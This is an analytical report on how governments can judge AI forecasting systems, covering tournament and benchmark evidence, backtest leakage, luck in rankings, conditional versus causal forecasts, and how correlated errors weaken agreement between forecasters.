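On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, the platform's seasonal tournament, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. The result got more attention than the professionals' series, but it is weaker evidence because the Cup has about fifty questions a season, by Astral Codex Ten's count, and hundreds of people and bots enter it. Preseen came third in the spring Cup and missed the top five in the summer one.

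Besides good judgement, the scoring also rewards forecasting early and updating whenever there is news, because a forecast earns points for as long as the question is open. The Hindustan Times says the most points go to those who were "closest for longest". Suppose a question stays open for 100 days, and partway through, news raises the right probability from 20 per cent to 90. A bot updates within the hour, and an equally skilled person notices two weeks later. If the event happens, the bot scores 100 × ln(90/20), or about 150 points, more than the person on each of those 14 days. Averaged over the 100 days, that is a lead of 21 points, slightly more than the professionals' average lead over the bots in mid-2025.

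A ministry may well want a forecaster that follows the news constantly, but the Cup cannot show whether the AI would have given the better forecast if both had known the same things. Metaculus's bot tournaments come closer to testing this because they score everyone at the moment the question closes and do not require entrants to update.

The human competition was also weaker. The Hindustan Times points out that the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best, and they were competing for shares of a $5,000 prize, a small reward for following dozens of questions over four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* calls such wins "more like exhibition results", even though its author works with Preseen and might be expected to promote them.

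### ForecastBench's claim of parity

The claim that AI has caught up with Superforecasters rests on a test called ForecastBench. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from Superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the system and the Superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about one time in seven. None of the four values is close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. The institute concluded that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

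The AI systems and the Superforecasters answered different questions. The 39 Superforecasters forecast once, on 21 July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering new questions ever since. To compare them, the institute adjusts for how hard the questions were. For questions taken from prediction markets, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, recomputed these scores. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the Superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so the Superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on its own, later questions. The intervals for these margins mostly overlap, running from 0.0016 to 0.0354 for the Superforecasters and from 0.0055 to 0.0403 for Cassi.

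The institute promised a new round with Superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from 19 November, nevertheless makes a stronger claim than the institute did. It describes AI forecasters as able to "equal or beat top human performance" and gives ForecastBench and the Cup as examples.

### The 2024 baseline

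Good Judgment, which sells Superforecasters' forecasts, objects that the comparison is unfair because AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed at its 2024 level. Its *Not So Fast* adds that the Superforecasters in that test worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. It says they normally work in teams, which did better than individuals in randomised trials.

These criticisms of ForecastBench are fair. But in the same article, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmarks up to date and cited the "large margin" by which professionals were winning there. Less than six weeks later, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the professionals' margin had fallen to 1.25 points in the spring round. Those professionals were forecasting in 2026 and could talk to one another.

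The adjustment for difficulty has passed at least one check. It would mislead if beating the market were easier on some kinds of question and the Superforecasters had been given more of those. Dominus found that their mix of questions should have worsened their score by only 0.0006.

Other features of the comparison favour the humans. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that it compares a single AI forecast with the median of a crowd, and crowds usually beat their own members. This objection is weaker for Cassi's system, which combines several models. Markets may also have become harder to beat since 2024, now that AI systems trade on them. If so, an AI that beats today's market by 0.0173 has done better than the Superforecasters did.

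ForecastBench alone cannot show that AI forecasters would match a team of Superforecasters today. But together with Metaculus's results, it makes it unlikely that humans have a large lead on short-term questions like those tested.

### Leaks in backtests

Live questions come in slowly, so developers also test their systems on past questions whose outcomes are already known. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026), Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, all at FutureSearch, built a backtest of 1,417 questions first asked in October 2025. They stored about 16 million web documents from that time so that every system searches the same frozen copy of the web. With this many questions, they can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score.

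The weakness of backtests is that the answers can leak in. A model may have read about the outcome during training, or a search may return an article updated after the event. Using a stored copy of the web prevents only leaks through search. When Liptay and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data extended to January 2026, the model appeared to use knowledge of events after October 2025.

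Even a few leaked answers matter when forecasting scores are close. In their own backtest on ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.108 for their system and 0.111 for Superforecasters. A leaked answer can reduce the error on a question from around 0.11 to almost nothing, so leaks on just 3 per cent of the questions would be enough to produce the whole lead. Alur and colleagues used another language model to check for leaks and found them in 1.65 per cent of search results. Some of those leaks may have been harmless, but the system reads many results for each question, so the share of questions affected could be higher.

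A model's training data can also improve its forecasts without containing the outcomes. In its test of Claude Opus 5, FutureSearch checked a sample of the model's search queries and found no terms that had become relevant only after the forecast dates. It still could not rule out that training on more recent news had helped the model choose what to search for.

Developers can avoid most of this by testing only models whose training ended before the questions were written, as Liptay and colleagues did in their main comparison. But the newest models, which a ministry is likely to be offered, can't be tested this way until newer questions are available. Backtests are most useful for comparing two versions of a system with similar training dates. They are much less convincing as evidence that a machine has outperformed people who made their forecasts without knowing the outcomes.

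### Lucky winners

With 173 bots in a tournament, some will do well by luck. According to Metaculus, the 95 per cent intervals of the top ten in the spring bot tournament were about 8.5 points wide on average, which implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. If all 173 bots had been equally good, the luckiest would, on average, have finished nearly 6 points above its true level. The gap between first and tenth place was 5.0 points. The ranking is therefore poor evidence that the winner, GreeneiBot2, is better than the bot in tenth place.

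It is good evidence that both are better than the average bot. A score of zero is average, and the top ten averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, far more than luck could explain. A ministry that hires the winner will probably get a good forecaster but should expect somewhat worse results than the winning ones.

ForecastBench tests many systems and keeps adding new ones. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one Superforecaster who predicted that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Early leads can also fade. Good Judgment reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the Superforecasters on the benchmark's preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one was by April.

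Dominus tested whether any of 527 entries had beaten the market prices they were shown, and 437 were clearly worse than the prices. If the other 90 were exactly as good as them, about two would look significantly better by chance. Two did, Cassi's system and the Superforecasters' median, but neither result remains significant after correcting for the 527 tests.

Dominus argues that these two results should be read without the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. This is reasonable for the Superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start. The argument is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had already selected because it led the same leaderboard.

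Trading profits have the same problem in a more extreme form, since nobody publishes a list of the traders who lost. The Preseen co-founder who turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi multiplied his money about 55,000 times. Someone with no skill who keeps betting at fair odds has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that. If 55,000 such people bet in the way that maximized their chance, about one would be expected to succeed, and newspapers would cover that person. Preseen's two bots also came second and fifth in Metaculus's spring bot tournament, which is separate evidence of skill. But the profit by itself cannot show how much of it was due to skill. Judging that would require seeing every bet and knowing how many other accounts had tried something similar.

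Profits also depend on how well a system bets, not just how well it forecasts. Stair AI (2026), which sells tools for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents bet on the football World Cup. It reports that 68 per cent of them would have made more money from the same forecasts if they had sized their bets to match their own probabilities. The figure comes from a press release, but the general point is easy to believe, since even a good forecaster can lose money by betting too much, and a few large bets can make a fortune for a mediocre one.

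### Records of systems that no longer exist

By the time a system has a long record, its developer has usually replaced it. For example, Metaculus's spring round ended in April, but the analysis came out in September. Metaculus also lets developers change their bots during a season, so one bot's score can be an average over several systems.

Replacing only the model can noticeably change a forecasting system's accuracy. Liptay and colleagues reran a forecasting method with Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Gemini 3.0 Pro, keeping the research and prompt the same, and the Brier score improved from 0.138 to 0.129. Developers can reasonably say that most changes are improvements like this one, so an old record should understate how good the current system is.

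Newer models probably forecast better on average, but there are exceptions. Metaculus runs its own bots with identical prompts, and in the spring the one using GPT-5.1 averaged 11.32 points while the one using the newer GPT-5.2 averaged 8.62, both set to reason at length. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be chance. The reasoning setting seems to matter more. GPT-5.1 averaged only 4.56 on its standard setting, and the longer setting scored higher in all eight pairs of bots that Metaculus compared. A supplier that switched to the standard setting to save money would be selling a worse forecaster under the same name.

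A track record also depends on how many runs go into each forecast. Liptay and colleagues ran one agent eight times on each of 200 hard questions, and on 38 per cent of them, some runs gave a final forecast above 50 per cent and others below. A record earned by averaging several runs is weak evidence of how well a cheaper service that makes only one will perform.

### What a record for public use should contain

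A public body that wants to rely on an AI forecaster should ask for, or build, a record with the following in it:

- Every forecast, with the time it was made, including the questions the system failed to answer and those that the organisers cancelled. Metaculus cancelled 30 of its 327 spring questions, and its software rejects the very worst numerical forecasts, so bots escape the penalty for them.
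- The exact system behind each forecast: the model, its settings, the prompt, the number of runs and the date of every change. The developer should also disclose how many other versions it tried, since the best of twenty will look better than it is.
- Forecasts made at the same time, on the same questions, by whatever the body would otherwise use. For the ministry this means its own analysts, along with something simple such as the historical frequency of closures.
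- Questions and rulings from someone other than the supplier.
- The number of questions and an interval for every score, set against a margin that officials chose before they saw the results.
- Separate figures for each main subject and for low probabilities. If the system has given 80 events less than 5 per cent, officials need to know how many of them happened.
- Backtests in a table of their own, with the date on which each model's training ended.

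When the supplier changes the system, the ministry should run the old and new versions side by side for a few months. It should also run both on a stored set of past questions, which will show a serious drop in performance much sooner than live questions can.

Building a track record need not cost much. At $1 to $8 each, 1,700 forecasts would cost $1,700 to $13,600, and the analysts' time would cost more. A ministry that asked ten questions a week would have about 500 forecasts after a year. If its results varied as much as Metaculus's did in the spring, it would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2.3-point gap between the system and its own analysts. A single ministry's record on rare disasters will stay too short for decades, so several governments would have to use the same version of the system and pool their records.

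## From test questions to the questions governments ask

Even a record pooled by several governments would consist mostly of short-term questions with clear answers, because those resolve soonest. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) generates many of its questions from templates, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 per cent by a set date. A finance minister is more likely to ask whether a wage subsidy would hold unemployment down over the next five years, in a kind of downturn the country has never had.

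A model's good forecasts about protests are a reason to trust its forecast about a subsidy only if its skill carries over from one subject to the other. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested language models on events that happened after their training ended and found that accuracy varied sharply with the subject and wording of the question. Good Judgment pointed out in early 2026 that the ForecastBench questions with known outcomes tended to be short-range and on topics with plenty of data, while the longer-range questions had not yet been resolved.

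### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event given that another happens, such as the chance that unemployment rises if parliament passes a subsidy. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all sell such forecasts, but there is little evidence of how accurate they are. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. The institute does not seem to have published the test, so it is unclear which systems it covered or how much worse they did. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought AI forecasters were still behind top Superforecasters on these questions but expected gradual improvement. They are preparing a better test.

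ForecastBench originally approached the problem indirectly. Half of the 1,000 questions in each set paired two ordinary questions and asked for the probability of every combination: both events, only one of them, or neither. A conditional forecast follows by division:

P(unemployment rises | subsidy passes) = P(both) / P(subsidy passes)

If there is a 40 per cent chance that the subsidy passes and a 10 per cent chance that it passes and unemployment rises, the probability that unemployment rises if the subsidy passes is 25 per cent. Karger and colleagues left such paired questions out of the 200 they gave to Superforecasters, to save expensive human time, so the finding that AI has probably caught up with Superforecasters does not cover them.

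A track record on conditional questions also builds up slowly, because a forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each question depends on a law with a 1.5 per cent chance of passing, officials would need about 67 questions, on average, to get one they could score.

### How a helpful policy can look harmful

Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can point a government towards the wrong decision. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a recession, and governments adopt the wage subsidy in 80 per cent of recessions but only 20 per cent of other times. The subsidy works. It lowers the chance of rising unemployment from 70 to 60 per cent in a recession and from 20 to 10 per cent otherwise. In 100 such cases, the results would be:

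| | With the subsidy | Without the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | Unemployment rises in 24 of 40 cases | Unemployment rises in 7 of 10 cases |
| No recession | Unemployment rises in 1 of 10 cases | Unemployment rises in 8 of 40 cases |
| All cases | 25 of 50, or 50% | 15 of 50, or 30% |

The correct conditional forecasts are 50 per cent with the subsidy and 30 per cent without it. Most cases with a subsidy are recessions, so its adoption is a sign that the economy is already in trouble. A minister who only compared the two forecasts would wrongly conclude that the subsidy destroys jobs.

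What the minister needs is a causal forecast, which is the probability of an outcome if the decision-maker brings about a given action. Adopting the subsidy does not change the chance that a recession is coming, so that chance should stay at 50 per cent on both sides of the comparison:

With the subsidy: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

Without it: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%

The subsidy lowers the chance of rising unemployment by 10 points, while the conditional forecasts suggest that it raises the chance by 20.

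The same thing happens with real AI forecasts. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* (2026) describes asking Claude Opus 5 about a law that would pause the training of the most advanced AI systems in the United States. The model gave a 62 per cent chance of an AI-caused event with over $1 billion in damages if the law passed, and 8 per cent if it did not. It gave the law only a 1.5 per cent chance of passing, and reasoned that a government hostile to the law would adopt it only after a severe shock, which would probably also bring the damage. This is a sensible answer, but a policymaker who saw only the two percentages might oppose the law in the mistaken belief that the model had forecast that the law would cause disasters.

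### Asking for the effect of a decision

One way to get a causal forecast is to extend the calculation above to more variables. The forecaster estimates the outcome with and without the policy for each combination of background conditions, then averages the estimates, weighting the conditions the same way in both cases. Alexander notes that ten yes-or-no variables would give 1,024 combinations. Asking people for that many forecasts would be absurd, but machine forecasts at a dollar each would cost a ministry about $2,000 to cover both options. At least one company does something similar, although Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

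The method depends on choosing the right variables. If governments also tend to adopt the subsidy when a large employer is about to fail, and analysts leave this out, the subsidy will still look worse than it is. Including every available variable would also distort the estimate. Business confidence six months after the decision is partly a result of the subsidy, so holding it fixed would remove some of the effect the minister wants to know about.

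FutureSearch takes a simpler approach. It tells its forecaster to imagine advising the person who is about to decide, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical, including how other people would react. The company says this produces causal forecasts when four conditions hold:

- A specific person is making the decision.
- That person supplies the relevant background.
- The decision is coming soon.
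- It would be hard to reverse.

The method fits grantmaking well, since one funder decides this season and cannot easily get the money back. It fits most government policy badly. For example, a cabinet and a parliament would decide on the wage subsidy over many months, and the next government could abolish it. The method fits much better when a minister has to decide this week whether to buy fuel. FutureSearch's evidence that the method works is that the reasoning looks like a good human adviser's. FutureSearch reports no test against outcomes and says that it did not fix the AI law example.

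Such a test is hard to run, because a government either adopts a policy or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. (Scoring forecasts that depend on an action has further problems, which a later section covers.)

### Testing causal forecasts in a strategy game

To get around this, the Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade and fight. Researchers can save a game, change one thing, and play it to the end both with and without the change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the first version of the test, in which models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast what will happen up to 210 turns later.

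In two pilots, Lee and colleagues either changed one civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. All nine models they tested forecast the altered game better when told of the change, but the gains were small. In a separate check on Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score rose from 0.169 on ordinary questions to 0.360 when the condition was a change to a republic, which is worse than answering 50 per cent every time. A dummy condition left the score almost unchanged at 0.165, so the conditional wording itself did not cause the higher score. Lee and colleagues call the pilots demonstrations, and the pilots are too small to show how much accuracy a ministry would lose by asking about the effects of a policy.

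Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a larger test in the same game, with eleven language models and 475 simulated worlds. They compared the size of the effect that each model predicted with the effect that actually followed. The score is

1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the real effects)

so a perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that predicts no effect every time scores 0. If a change adds 10 cities and a model predicts 25, the error is 15 and the score is −0.5. The model would have done better to ignore the change.

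All eleven models scored below zero in the main setting, and nine scored below −0.3. Claude Opus 5 did best, at −0.08. Most predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but their forecasts changed too much, often about as much for a trivial edit as for a substantive one. A finance minister who asked a similar system about the subsidy might get the right direction but badly overestimate the number of jobs saved.

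Skill at ordinary forecasting was a poor guide to skill at predicting effects or giving advice. GLM-5.3 was the best of the models at forecasting quantities such as treasury and city counts, but was below average at predicting the direction of effects. In a smaller study, four models advised another AI on its plans in the game. Kimi K3 had the best ordinary forecasts of the four, so a government choosing an adviser by forecasting score alone would have picked it. But its advice lowered the average result by 0.66 points, while advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised it by 1.40 and 1.28. The study used only 36 worlds, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

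GPT-5.6 Sol's score for the size of effects rose from −0.60 to 0.13 when Li and colleagues gave it extra tools and a manual of Freeciv's rules and regularities. Better knowledge of how the system works seems to help a lot. A finance ministry could supply its own economic models and past evaluations, but it has no such manual for the economy. Employers and unions also adapt, whereas the players in Freeciv follow fixed rules. The study tested language models reading a fixed report, so commercial AI forecasters might do better.

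### Questions about the distant future

Some ForecastBench questions have eight horizons, from 7 days to 10 years. The benchmark started in 2024, so its first ten-year forecasts won't resolve until 2034, when nobody will be using the systems that made them. Alexander found only one encouraging study of long-range accuracy, and it covered human forecasts over 25 years.

Freeciv offers a rough substitute, since 200 turns take little time to play. Across the nine models that Lee and colleagues compared, the average Brier score for yes-or-no questions worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50 per cent. Most of the models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but the results are a reason not to assume that skill at three months implies skill at ten years.

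More capable models can even do worse on some long-range questions. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for a range of possible values, such as the number of new infections on a future date. In a simulated epidemic that grew exponentially until public-health measures stopped it, models with higher general ability made worse forecasts (a correlation of −0.62 between ability and accuracy). When growth was linear before the same kind of sudden drop, the more capable models did better (a correlation of 0.61). The more capable models were better at spotting exponential growth, but then extended it too far.

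Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on COVID-19 in 60 countries, American house prices before the crash, hyperinflation, and measles before the vaccine. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s. Its response included the possibility that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its central forecast followed the trend and was about seven million times too high.

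Yes-or-no questions can hide such errors. Suppose two forecasters both give a 70 per cent chance that infections will pass 1,000 a day, but one thinks they might reach 5,000 and the other 5 million. They would get the same Brier score on this question, but a health ministry ordering hospital beds needs to know which is right. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about ranges to ForecastBench in autumn 2026, which should help.

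These tests were harsher than normal use. The models mostly saw unlabelled numbers, and in the tests on real data Merrill and colleagues kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. Telling the models that the numbers were COVID-19 cases in a particular country reversed the pattern, so that more capable models did better, but they may have remembered how the pandemic went. Naming the hyperinflation data made no difference, although the models could identify the crisis when asked. Officials should therefore ask for the whole range, and ask separately what would end the current trend and when.

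### Forecasts of AI progress

Governments also ask about things that have never happened. A later section covers unprecedented emergencies, but progress in AI is a useful test because many forecasts about it can already be checked against outcomes.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 Superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks and nearer events. Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated progress in AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models did significantly better than expected on three standard tests, and that Superforecasters underestimated progress the most.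 A government that wanted advice on AI in particular could not have learned this from the overall score.

Forecasters made similar errors in 2026. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters said in the summer that AI had a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. He counts this forecast as a failure. In July, Astral Codex Ten reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer Metaculus Cup. A bot won it in September. In a survey published in February, the median Superforecaster expected AI to beat ForecastBench's human benchmark by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. Five months later, the institute reported that AI had probably reached parity.

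One explanation is that the misses reflect a single mistake. AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a forecaster who underestimates general progress will get many questions wrong at once. Suppose ten events each have a 5 per cent chance. If they are independent, the chance that all ten happen is about 1 in 10 trillion, so seeing them all happen would be strong evidence that the forecasts were wrong. If they all depend on the same breakthrough, the chance that all ten happen is still 5 per cent, and ten misses are no stronger evidence against the forecasts than one. On this view, forecasters had bad luck between 2022 and 2026, and their future errors should include overestimates as well as underestimates.

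The other explanation is that good forecasters' usual method fails for AI. They start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for current conditions. This works for elections and wars, but new AI capabilities have no such history. People who extended trends in computing power and performance have done better, although this is normally a risky way to forecast.

The evidence somewhat favours the second explanation, because the errors continued for four years, and by 2026 forecasters had seen plenty of earlier surprises. But people picked out the most striking examples afterwards, and nobody keeps a list of the AI breakthroughs that forecasters rightly called unlikely. Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 88 per cent for the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming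 test, when the actual result was 81 per cent. Their forecasts were too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, partly because they expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores. Better trend lines would not have prevented that mistake about companies' behaviour.

A large set of AI questions, written in advance, would settle whether the errors keep going in the same direction. Until then, a ministry that uses an AI forecaster to plan for AI's effects should also plan for faster progress than the forecaster predicts. Telling the system to assume fast progress doesn't seem to be enough. Researchers at the institute told Alexander that it then raises all its AI-related probabilities without working out the consequences of fast progress.

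### Checking forecasts before the outcome is known

A government that can't wait 20 years to score a forecast can still check whether the system's forecasts contradict each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) develops this idea. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that a strait closes before 2030 and a 15 per cent chance that it closes before 2035. At least one of these must be wrong, because any closure before 2030 is also a closure before 2035.

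A pair of bets can express the size of the error in money. A trader could sell, for 20 cents, a contract that pays one dollar if the strait closes before 2030, and buy the matching 2035 contract for 15 cents. If the strait closes before 2030, the two payouts cancel out. If it closes between 2030 and 2035, the trader receives a dollar, and if it stays open, neither contract pays. The trader gains at least 5 cents in every case, and economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

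In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the largest guaranteed profit that a trader could make from inconsistencies in language models' forecasts of stock returns. The inconsistency was substantial and grew when the events had more complicated logical connections. Irrelevant details in the question could make it ten times as large. An official can easily test for this effect by adding an irrelevant paragraph to a question and seeing whether the forecast changes.

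Conditional forecasts can be checked too. For the AI law, Claude Opus 5's figures imply an overall chance of disaster of

1.5% × 62% + 98.5% × 8% ≈ 8.8%

If the model gave 15 per cent when asked about disasters without mentioning the law, the forecasts would contradict one another.

Failing such a check proves that something is wrong, but forecasts can pass it and still be inaccurate or misleading. A forecaster who gave the strait a 1 per cent chance of closing in each decade could be consistent even if the real chance was 20 per cent. Developers can also adjust a system's answers to make them agree without adding any knowledge of the world. The conditional forecasts about the wage subsidy pass the check, since 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 30% gives the correct overall figure of 40 per cent, but they would still lead the minister to reject a policy that works.

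Consistency checks are therefore most useful for ruling systems out. A government can also ask for forecasts of earlier milestones, such as what should have happened by 2028 if a forecast for 2045 is on course. But accuracy about 2028 may be weak evidence of accuracy about 2045. In the 2022 tournament, Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on near-term questions overall, so those results give officials no reason to prefer either group's view of the end of the century. Alexander suggests testing an AI more directly by removing everything it knows about recent events and asking it to forecast them. This would give results without a long wait, provided researchers could be sure that none of that knowledge remained.

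### Is there a limit to forecasting accuracy?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI, however capable it becomes, will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly teams with simple automated tools. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they argue that such events have a high "irreducible error", meaning randomness that no forecaster can remove, and that human performance is already close to the limit.

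The first part of the argument must be partly right. If an event has a 12 per cent chance given everything anyone could know, the best possible expected Brier score is 0.1056, the fixed term in the earlier calculation. But the limit depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose the chance of a closure is 75 per cent in 10 out of 100 similar cases and 5 per cent in the other 90. The average is still 12 per cent, but a forecaster who can tell the two kinds of case apart can get the expected score down to 0.0615.

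People may miss some of that information because they don't have time to look for it. Telling the Future describes how Preseen's system read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board to answer one Metaculus question. Those results were effectively inaccessible to most human forecasters. No search can uncover other information, such as a naval commander's private plans.

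The 2026 results do not show whether the level of top human forecasters is a ceiling for AI. AI forecasters have roughly reached that level, but this would happen whether or not they could go on to exceed it. Metaculus's bot team barely gained on the professionals between spring and summer, as one would expect near a ceiling, but the summer score is too imprecise to show whether progress has stopped. In July, 17 AI entries ranked above Superforecasters in ForecastBench's early results for questions built from data series. But many of those questions concern share prices or economic statistics, while Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction is about geopolitics.

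Alexander thinks another year or two of results should be enough to tell whether the prediction is right. It would be wrong if AI forecasters clearly pulled ahead of teams of professionals with their own software on questions about wars and elections. If it is right, governments could still get forecasts as good as the best human ones for a few dollars, but they should not expect better models to make wars and elections much more predictable.

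## When agreement between forecasters counts as evidence

Scott Alexander collected three forecasts of the chance that respiratory infections would be halved by 2040. Two AI forecasters gave 7 and 8.8 per cent, and a human Superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. On Astral Codex Ten, he responded, "Not bad!" An official who got three similarly close forecasts about the strait would probably feel surer than with only one.

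The agreement between the three forecasts is some reason to trust them, because a system that had misread the question or relied on an invented fact would probably have given an answer further from the others. But it is weak evidence that the true chance of halving colds in 14 years is about 8 per cent. Halving colds that quickly is obviously a long shot, and forecasters who know only that are likely to pick a low number. All three systems could also have made the same mistake, such as reading too much into the failure of past cold vaccines, which FutureSearch's system gave as one of its reasons.

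Even the human forecast may not be independent, because Telling the Future reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. Alexander does not say whether this forecaster did.

### Why forecasts match

Forecasters can give the same answer for at least four reasons:

- They found the same good evidence. Two competent forecasters who know how often the strait has closed, and what nearby navies are doing, should end up close together.
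- They learned from the same material. Developers train most large language models on much of the same public text, so a mistaken belief that is common in that text can end up in all of them.
- They read the same sources. Two systems that search for news about the strait on the same morning may both find one news agency's story, and if the story is wrong, both forecasts will be too. (A later section covers stories that someone has planted.)
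- One copied the other, or both copied a market price.

The cause affects what officials should believe. Suppose straits like this one close in 5 per cent of comparable periods, and an AI forecaster's evidence raises that to 12 per cent. A second forecaster also starts from 5 per cent and arrives at 12. If both used the same evidence, the answer is still 12. But if the second used unrelated evidence, officials should count both pieces. Each multiplies the odds of a closure by about 2.6, so

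0.0526 × 2.59 × 2.59 ≈ 0.353

where 0.0526 is 5 per cent written as odds. Odds of 0.353 are a probability of 26 per cent. A ministry with a threshold of 15 per cent should wait in one case and buy fuel in the other, although it received the same two numbers. *Partial information* is the statisticians' name for this way of thinking, and the *Partial Information Framework* (2015) builds a method for combining forecasts on it.

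### The effective number of forecasters

The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent forecasters that would provide as much information as a correlated group. It depends on the error correlation, *r*, which is 0 if the forecasters' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

Suppose *n* forecasters have errors with the same variance, *s*², and every pair has correlation *r*. The error of their average then has the variance

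*s*² · (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

If the forecasters were independent, this would be *s*²/*n*. The effective number is the size of the independent group that would do equally well:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*r*, so there is a ceiling that no number of extra forecasters can break through.

| Error correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | Ceiling |
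|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | None |
| 0.21 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The 0.21 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which five small models, each prompted in two ways, judged which of two AI answers was better. The ten judges therefore provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. When their votes were used to compare AI systems, treating the votes as independent made a difference look statistically significant in up to 28 per cent of comparisons where a correct test found no significant difference.

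Agreement between copies of one model is even weaker evidence. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) let copies of a small model bet against one another on questions about common misconceptions. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies were no more accurate than five, and neither group was more accurate than a single copy answering alone. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), a paper on combining forecasts, makes the general point that adding forecasters does not reduce a bias caused by shared information.

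### How correlated are AI forecasts?

The 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a preprint by Spiro (2026) that is the most direct attempt to answer this question. Spiro gave 568 Metaculus questions with known outcomes to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models could not search and had to reply with only a number. Spiro subtracted the outcome from each forecast, so a forecast of 70 per cent for an event that did not happen has an error of +0.7.

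The average correlation between the errors of any two of the three models was 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed this correlation. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Spiro says that the three together are equivalent to about 1.3 independent models, but the formula gives 1.2. The maximum for any number of models this closely correlated is 1.3.

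Spiro then looked for signs that the models' bias had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd moved towards the models' answers. But it also moved towards the eventual outcomes, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. The test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule one out.

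Models may have learned some of their bias from what people had written. Before ChatGPT was released, the Metaculus crowd overestimated most in the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87, though this covers only five subjects and could be chance. If the models did learn the bias this way, a human and a machine could agree because the machine had learned the human's mistake.

### Two perfect forecasters with the same errors

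Spiro's measure has a serious weakness. Suppose two perfect forecasters predict coin flips, and both give a 50 per cent chance of heads every time. Both have an error of −0.5 when the coin lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails. Their errors have a correlation of exactly 1 because both are predicting the same unpredictable flips, even though neither forecaster has a bias or a blind spot.

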